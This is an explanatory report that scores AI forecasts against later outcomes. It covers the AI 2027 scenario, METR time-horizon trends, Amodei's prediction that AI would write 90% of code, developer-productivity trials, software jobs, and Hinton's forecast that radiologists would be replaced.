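The grading uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, which compares how fast a quantity is moving with how fast it moved in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means the two speeds are equal, and 0.5 means the quantity is moving half as fast. If the pace stays constant, the time needed to reach a given level is the scenario's time divided by the multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.5 means it takes twice as long.

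Early in 2026 the authors estimated that progress on their numerical predictions for 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about eighteen months, a delay ratio of about 1.5. When they graded again in August 2026, they estimated 70% to 90%, with a central estimate of 75% (a delay ratio of 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 1.4). They estimated that continuing at 75% would bring fully automated coding in mid-2027.

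These figures depend on the averaging method. The 65% comes from averaging within each category first and then across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so it must have grown closer to the scenario's pace than most other things did. The forecasters prefer the lower figure because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become. The rise from 65% to 75% is also hard to interpret, because in August they dropped their old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power.

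Software benchmarks were among the categories where progress was slower than predicted in 2025. According to a comment in the online thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best score on SWE-bench was about 64% when the scenario came out and was forecast in the scenario to reach 85% by the end of August. It reached about 75% by then, roughly half the expected gain. It was still below 85% at the end of the year, which gives a delay ratio of at least 1.8.

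By August 2026, the largest error in AI 2027 was its forecast of public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the survey the forecasters used. AI's speed-up of software research was also behind the forecast, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Among the predictions without numbers, they judged the section on coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. But China had not merged its AI companies into a national project, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026. The race between American companies was also closer than AI 2027 predicted, with the leader zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

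The speed-up in research may since have caught up with the scenario. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz interprets this as several months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

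The scenario also moved faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland's median estimate for when an AI could outperform the best human coders was about 2030, not the scenario's 2027. *AI 2027 Update*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had advised on the project, tracked how such estimates changed. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved back to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI was improving faster on METR's tests. FutureSearch moved its own estimate from 2032 to 2031.

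### Time horizons

METR measures AI by its time horizon, the length of task that a system completes about half the time. METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time that skilled people need as the measure of difficulty. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the AI may take much less time.

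In March 2025, the best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 50 minutes, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR said at the time that the doubling might have sped up to every three to five months in 2024, but this was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

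Anyone can turn such a trend into a forecast. If the horizon starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}.$$

A starting point of 50 minutes would grow over 20 months to about 6 hours in November 2026 if it doubled every seven months, or to about 27 hours if it doubled every four months.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The table scores five forecasts against these figures. For the first two, the delay ratio compares the time it took to reach 27 hours with the time the trend implied.

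| Forecast | Made | What it implied | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 | About 6 hours by November 2026 | True sooner than forecast | 0.6 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, doubling every 170 days | August 2025 | 15 to 16 hours by November 2026 | True sooner than forecast | 0.8 |
| Julian Schrittwieser | September 2025 | A full working day by mid-2026 | True on time | 0.5 |
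| Ajeya Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | True on time | 0.9 |
| Ajeya Cotra, revised forecast | March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Still open | – |

METR's long-run average was too slow because it gave the slow years before 2024 as much weight as the faster ones after. Earlier in 2025, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had overestimated the pace. He had seen good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he calculated that the doubling time had been 135 days so far in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He forecast a doubling time of 170 days, assuming that growth would slow again. Extending the 135-day pace would have given a horizon of about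 25 hours in November 2026.

The forecast by Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, came true months early. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true horizon could have been shorter than a working day. According to Understanding AI, the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test suite, and METR's staff urged people not to treat the estimate as certain.

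In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted on her blog Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year AI systems would be able to do tasks that take a person 24 hours. That was her median, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this was far too low. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. She also argued that people can often split a month-long project into smaller pieces, so an AI that can do 80-hour tasks might manage much longer ones.

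Her original forecast has turned out better than her correction. Even if the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach only about 35 hours by the end of December. METR now uses harder tasks, so the old suite might have given a higher figure. But an excellent forecaster quadrupled a nearly correct estimate because of a single noisy measurement. In an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, respondents on average gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which fits the outcome so far.

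In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are plausible, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 suite and estimated the rest. Forecasts of the growth rate are therefore better supported than forecasts of a particular number of hours, such as Schrittwieser's and Cotra's.

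Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems had already passed the easier range by March 2025, so there was good reason to expect growth to slow, but it sped up.

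### Cotra's other forecasts

Cotra also took part in the AI Digest survey and came third of 421 respondents. She was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. Like the other respondents, she greatly underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when AI would transform the economy was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates put the gain at around 200%. Her figure came mainly from a study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, which left researchers less room for improvement. She had said that she was least sure of this input.

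In January 2026 she listed ten tasks to test her forecasts for the year. She gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of the five easier tasks by the end of December, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her interim scores in August.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
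| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
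| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If the year had ended then, and the unclear, close and ambiguous tasks had counted as failures, eight of Cotra's ten forecasts would have been on the right side of 50%. Her Brier score would have been 0.16, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities. The main dispute is over the maths paper. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions by August, but critics doubted that they could write up the results well enough. Cotra thought that AI had beaten her forecast in spirit, and counting the task as done would worsen her score to 0.22.

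She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, which corresponds to delay ratios of about 0.7 to 0.8. Maths was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

The claim that forecasts have been too low is best supported for language and maths benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, when even paid forecasters with good records made predictions that were far too low. It also holds for maths in 2026, and for revenue in 2025 even among people who expected very rapid progress. It does not hold for altered images in 2022, SWE-bench in 2025 or public concern about AI. *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress, according to both of its own gradings.

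The accuracy of forecasts has depended as much on who made them as on the year. Hypermind's general forecasters twice underestimated scores on the MMLU benchmark, while a specialist who wrote down his reasoning was about right in 2023. People who publish detailed scenarios of very fast progress have more often overestimated it. Comparing outcomes only with cautious forecasts therefore makes it look as if AI always exceeds expectations.

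Forecasts also look less cautious when the measure is closer to real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success is a matter of judgment.

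The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's data badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. His extrapolation from METR's data for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that *AI 2027* overstates the length of task AI can complete in real work by a factor of more than 100.

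That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks people gave the AI were impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of very roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Even so, a 2025 forecast that AI would handle day-long tasks by now would be right about METR's tests but wrong about the average research task inside OpenAI.

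## Forecasts of how much code AI would write

Software development is the best-documented test of forecasts about what share of tasks AI would do. Programmers keep code in shared repositories that log every change, so a company can at least try to count the lines an AI system wrote.

The boldest forecast came from Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The first deadline was 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second was 10 March 2026.

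He gave no probability for this forecast and did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. In the same talk, however, he put 70% to 80% on a broader forecast that AI would match Nobel prize winners in many fields within two to four years. He thought people would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. While that work remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive, though he thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" too.

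### Scoring the 90% forecast

Amodei could have meant all code or only the code at his company. "Code" could mean the lines that engineers merge (add to the shared codebase, usually after a check) or also include scripts that someone runs once and throws away. AI could also write 90% of the lines while contributing much less than 90% of the value. The table scores each reading at the two deadlines and now. The delay ratios for the 90% forecast use six months, the end of the range that favours Amodei.

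| Reading | September 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of lines across the software industry | Not true | Not true | Not true | At least 3.4 |
| 90% of merged lines at Anthropic | Not true | Not true | Probably true later | At least 2.3 |
| 90% of all useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Not true | Cannot be scored | True later | About 1.2 to 2.3 |
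| 90% of the value of programmers' work | Not true | Not true | Not true | At least 3.4 |
| Essentially all lines across the industry | Not yet due | Not true | Not true | At least 1.7 |
| Essentially all merged lines at Anthropic | Not yet due | Not true | Cannot be scored | At least 1.1 |

Amodei defended the forecast with figures from his own company. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

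Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes this defence. Redwood, an AI safety group that had talked privately to Anthropic staff, believed AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if it included scripts and other useful code that nobody merged. These were an outsider's estimates, but Amodei's own range also allowed for a share well below 90%.

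Statements from Anthropic continued to conflict. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its programming tool Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code and that he had not made even small edits by hand for over two months. A spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, according to Nolan's (2026) *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. Cherny had still written no code by hand when Fortune (2026) interviewed him that June. He is an extreme case because he builds the tool he was using.

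Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more careful figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People typed less than 20%, because the count misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. By then, the company's leaders had publicly said the share was 90% or more if scripts and experimental code were counted. That broader share must have passed 90% between October 2025 and May 2026, which gives the delay ratio of 1.2 to 2.3.

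The share of merged lines that Claude did not write fell from about 50% in October 2025 to under 20% in May 2026. At that pace it would fall below 10% around October 2026, a delay ratio of a little over 3. Redwood had expected this to take nine to fifteen months from the original forecast, so even its sceptical estimate may have been slightly too early.

The wider industry was much further from 90%. In April 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, said that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in its repositories, and ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded after six months that the forecast had not come true. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from more than a quarter in October 2024, as McKenna (2024) reported, to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code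 is now written*. Google counts code that AI generates and engineers then approve.

No one measures the share for the whole industry, but several partial measures point the same way:

- In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).
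- A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the share at 47%, as Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reported.
- AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted pull requests (proposed changes that developers submit for review) in a million open-source repositories. The share with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.
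- On GitHub, the largest site for storing code, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

The GitHub figure probably understates AI's share, because people also use AI to write code in pull requests they open themselves. Even so, these numbers are far below 90%, and the twelve-month forecast of "essentially all" was off by even more.

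*Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, was planned as mockery on the forecast's first anniversary but concludes that the forecast might be true after all. It argues that people now use AI to generate apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI may account for over 90% of all lines of code produced. That could be right, but nobody counts code that never reaches a repository. This is also a generous reading of the forecast, because the forecaster was talking about what programmers do.

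The reading about value can be scored roughly from surveys. If AI multiplies the value of what a person produces by $u$, then AI accounts for a share

$$1 - \frac{1}{u}$$

of the total, so a 90% share would require a tenfold gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, around the time of the twelve-month deadline, and their median estimates of the gain ranged from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. That implies a share of 29% to 50%. The median respondent expected 2.5 times by March 2027, or 60%. In an Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that the company's best model let them produce about four times as much, which implies 75%, and Anthropic thought the real gain was lower.

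Amodei later judged his general record more favorably, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size is minor in a ten-year forecast, but it is at least twice the length of a six-month one.

### Forecasts from IBM, Microsoft and Meta

The day after Amodei's talk, IBM's CEO, Arvind Krishna, said that AI could write 20% to 30% of code, not 90% (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He gave no deadline, so his forecast can't be judged right or wrong. In September 2025 his estimate seemed closer than Amodei's to the actual share at most companies, but by late 2026 the industry's share was well above his range. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, forecast that AI would write 95% of code within five years, a deadline that has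 not yet passed.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on an earnings call in January 2025 that this would be the year when an AI agent had "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer". There is no agreed test for that, but Anthropic expects experienced engineers to take a goal and work out the method themselves, so Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks is a rough measure. That rate was 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% in November 2025, near Zuckerberg's deadline. Many Anthropic staff also thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May. Another copy of Claude judged the successes, so the rates may be too high. On a generous reading, the forecast is "true later", with a delay ratio of about 1.4.

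In April 2025 Zuckerberg also predicted that AI might do half of Meta's software development within a year, and that within 12 to 18 months it would write most of the code for the company's Llama models. Both deadlines have passed. Meta's 2026 target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they submit, but the target does not show how much code AI actually wrote, so these two forecasts cannot be scored. They were at least realistic, since the share of code written by AI at Google was already 75% in April 2026.

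### The METR trial

None of these forecasts covered how much faster programmers would finish their work with AI. METR measured that in a randomised trial in early 2025 and asked people to predict the result first.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, averaging over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal probability. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When allowed to use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor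 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The trial measured the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1.$$

The researchers used a regression to adjust for differences in task difficulty. They also described the study's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, asked them to predict the result, and paid them up to $50 or $100 depending on their accuracy. The table shows what each estimate implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

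| Estimate | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | –39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | –38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | –24% | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | –20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

Every group got even the direction of the effect wrong. The tasks developers expected to take longer usually did, so they were not bad at estimating in general. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and finishing the tasks barely changed their minds.

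The experts had reason for optimism, because two earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But one of those experiments asked programmers to build a very simple web server, the kind of self-contained task that AI handles well. The METR developers already knew their projects thoroughly, so AI had less to offer them, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of how things were done. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output.

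Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Sample size is a bigger concern. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown may have been tiny. For these developers and tools, the interval still rules out speed-ups like those the experts predicted. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

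METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

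The developers' original forecast that they would be 24% faster is well within the later interval for the returning group, while the experts' forecasts are at its edge. The developers' forecast may therefore have become accurate in less than a year. Self-reported gains are weak evidence for a forecast, since developers in the trial overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

### What happened to software jobs

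The share of code that AI writes does not determine how many programmers a company needs. If it did, Google would have needed far fewer of them by April 2026, and Anthropic hardly any. In September 2025 Amodei joked that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

The employment data are mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers, who mainly write code to other people's designs, separately from software developers, who also design software. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of programmers fell from roughly 140,000 to 120,000, while the number of developers and testers stayed at about 1.9 million. The number of programmers has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could write useful code, so AI cannot be the main cause of the decline. The Bureau projected that software development jobs would grow by 17% from 2023 to 2033.

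According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, a 2025 Stanford study found that entry-level software employment had dropped by nearly 20% since late 2022, while demand for experienced engineers held steady. That fits the concern behind Amodei's separate forecast about entry-level office jobs. But the drop started when AI wrote very little code, interest rates were rising, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic.

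Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. They used records from 718 firms up to March 2026, including code changes, task lists and calendars, and compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. They found no significant effect on employment. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but engineering jobs could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

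A calculation shows why the gains shrink on the way from code to output. Suppose writing code takes a fraction $p$ of the work of making software, and AI makes that part $s$ times faster. If nothing else changes, output per person rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from faster coding is limited by coding's share of the work, $p$, which Dubach (2026) puts at 25% to 35%. Doubling the speed of coding would then raise output by only 14% to 21%. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, output would rise by 33% to 54%, because people would still have to work out what to build, test it and keep it running. In that case, a firm that wanted no more software than before could manage with 65 to 75 people for every 100 it had. If cheaper software led customers to want a third to a half more of it, nobody would lose their job.

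AI's share of the code can also rise without people writing any less. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% was 1.6 times the engineer's daily output in 2024. Some of the remainder was automatically generated code or unattributed work by Claude, and engineers there clearly type much less than they did. But a lot of Claude's code was work that people wouldn't otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, it made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have been assigned to them for that long.

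All of this depends on people still doing the rest of the work. At Anthropic, reviewing code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it, and the company now has Claude review every proposed change too. It found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the faults behind past incidents on its website. If AI could do 90% of all the work instead of 30%, and do it almost instantly, the same formula would give a tenfold rise in output per person, and demand for software would have to grow as much to keep everyone employed.

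At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do, from start to finish. That would include the specification and design work that he had left to people in his forecast ten months earlier. The predicted period runs from around 20 July 2026 to around 20 January 2027, so the verdict is "still open", with about six weeks left.

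The prediction that AI will do "all" of an engineer's tasks will almost certainly fail. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that its staff still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Whether AI will do "most" of an engineer's tasks is harder to judge. At the leading AI companies it may already do so if each small fix counts as one task, but probably not if tasks are weighted by their value. Like the 2025 forecast, this one has no stated measure, so people will probably have the same argument about whether it came true.

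## Forecasts about single occupations: radiologists, bank staff, customer service and translators

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known forecast about a single occupation. At a Toronto conference, which Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. According to The New Republic, he added that "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already", and both deadlines have now passed.

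The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and neither objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosis from his advice about training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on AI, but whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists also depended on law, medical practice and demand for scans.

### Reading images

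The table scores several readings of the claim that deep learning would do better than radiologists. The delay ratios use the five-year deadline.

| Reading | After five years | After ten years | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at finding one condition in one kind of image | True on time | True on time | – |
| Better than most radiologists at reading a whole region of the body | Not true | True on time, for the abdomen | About 2 |
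| Better at difficult scans of every kind | Not true | Not true | At least 2 |
| Radiologists no longer read scans | Not true | Not true | At least 2 |

Read narrowly, Hinton's prediction came true almost at once. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. Companies have since built tools that beat radiologists on tests for hundreds of diseases. But most of these tools detect only one finding in one kind of image, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality.

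A system that could read a whole region of the body as well as specialists came much later. In September 2026 Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published a model that looks for 146 findings in 18 structures of the abdomen. According to the abstract of *RADAR*, it learned from more than 400,000 CT examinations and the doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to mark up the images by hand. In a test on scans from 300 patients, its average performance was better than that of all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The comparison used only scans, whereas hospital doctors normally also have the patient's history and laboratory results.

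General-purpose AI models have improved quickly on difficult radiology cases, though from a low base. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists and AI models on 50 hard cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

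The laboratory then built a harder version with 200 cases and asked each model to state its confidence. A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists. Several models lost many points by guessing when they should have left the case to a doctor. The laboratory chose cases that radiologists find difficult, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the models read routine scans.

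In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton described his forecast in the broadest of these ways, saying he had predicted that in about five years "radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore". According to a 2024 estimate, only 48% of radiologists in the US used AI at all.

### The advice to stop training

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists rested on the checkable claim that there were already plenty of them. After medical school, an American radiologist needs a preliminary year, four years of residency and one or two years of further specialisation. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would therefore finish in 2026 or 2027, just after Hinton's later deadline, and would find employers short of staff.

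The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Works in Progress puts the average lower, at $520,000, which is 48% above the 2015 average, or roughly a tenth after inflation. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The radiology staff of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has grown by 55% since the forecast that radiologists would become obsolete, to more than 400, according to *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025). The national figure is a better guide, because the Mayo Clinic is a rich institution with an AI team of 40 in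 its radiology department.

The growth may well continue. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. Researchers expect the workforce to grow by 26% or more over three decades, according to Knowable Magazine. Both projections rest on the disputed assumption that AI will not change the job drastically. A radiologist who qualifies now could work until the 2050s, so Hinton's advice could still look better in hindsight, but anyone who followed it has missed a decade of high pay and plentiful jobs. The New Republic's author, a trainee radiologist, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

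There is also a case for training radiologists even if AI reads most scans better than they do. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Trainees learn to read difficult scans by reading thousands of easy ones, and AI is most likely to take over the easy ones.

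Hinton has corrected himself several times. In 2023 he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. If that proves right, AI will match them between 2033 and 2038, a delay ratio of 3.4 to 4.4. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would mean about 2031. He told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. In the 2026 interview he called his forecast "a bad prediction" and himself "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he thinks radiologists will go on doing other things and no longer claims to know whether there will be fewer of them.

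### Why there are more radiologists than in 2016

Radiologists do much more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time on it. The rest went on supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and other work. As with coding, the task's share of the job limits the gain. If reading takes a fraction $p$ of radiologists' time, AI saves a fraction $f$ of that, and the number of cases changes by a factor $D$, the number of radiologists needed, as a multiple of the original number, is

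$$D(1 - pf).$$

In the test of the abdominal model, AI help cut reading time by 30.7%. If reading takes 36% of radiologists' time ($p = 0.36$) and the number of cases doesn't grow, a hospital would need 89 radiologists for every 100 it had before. But American radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so hospitals would have needed about 111 for every 100 even if every radiologist had saved that much time.

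One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that 36% is too low, because the study counted meals and included radiologists who mainly teach or carry out procedures. The objection is fair, but if reading took 70% of the time, the same calculation would still give 98 for every 100.

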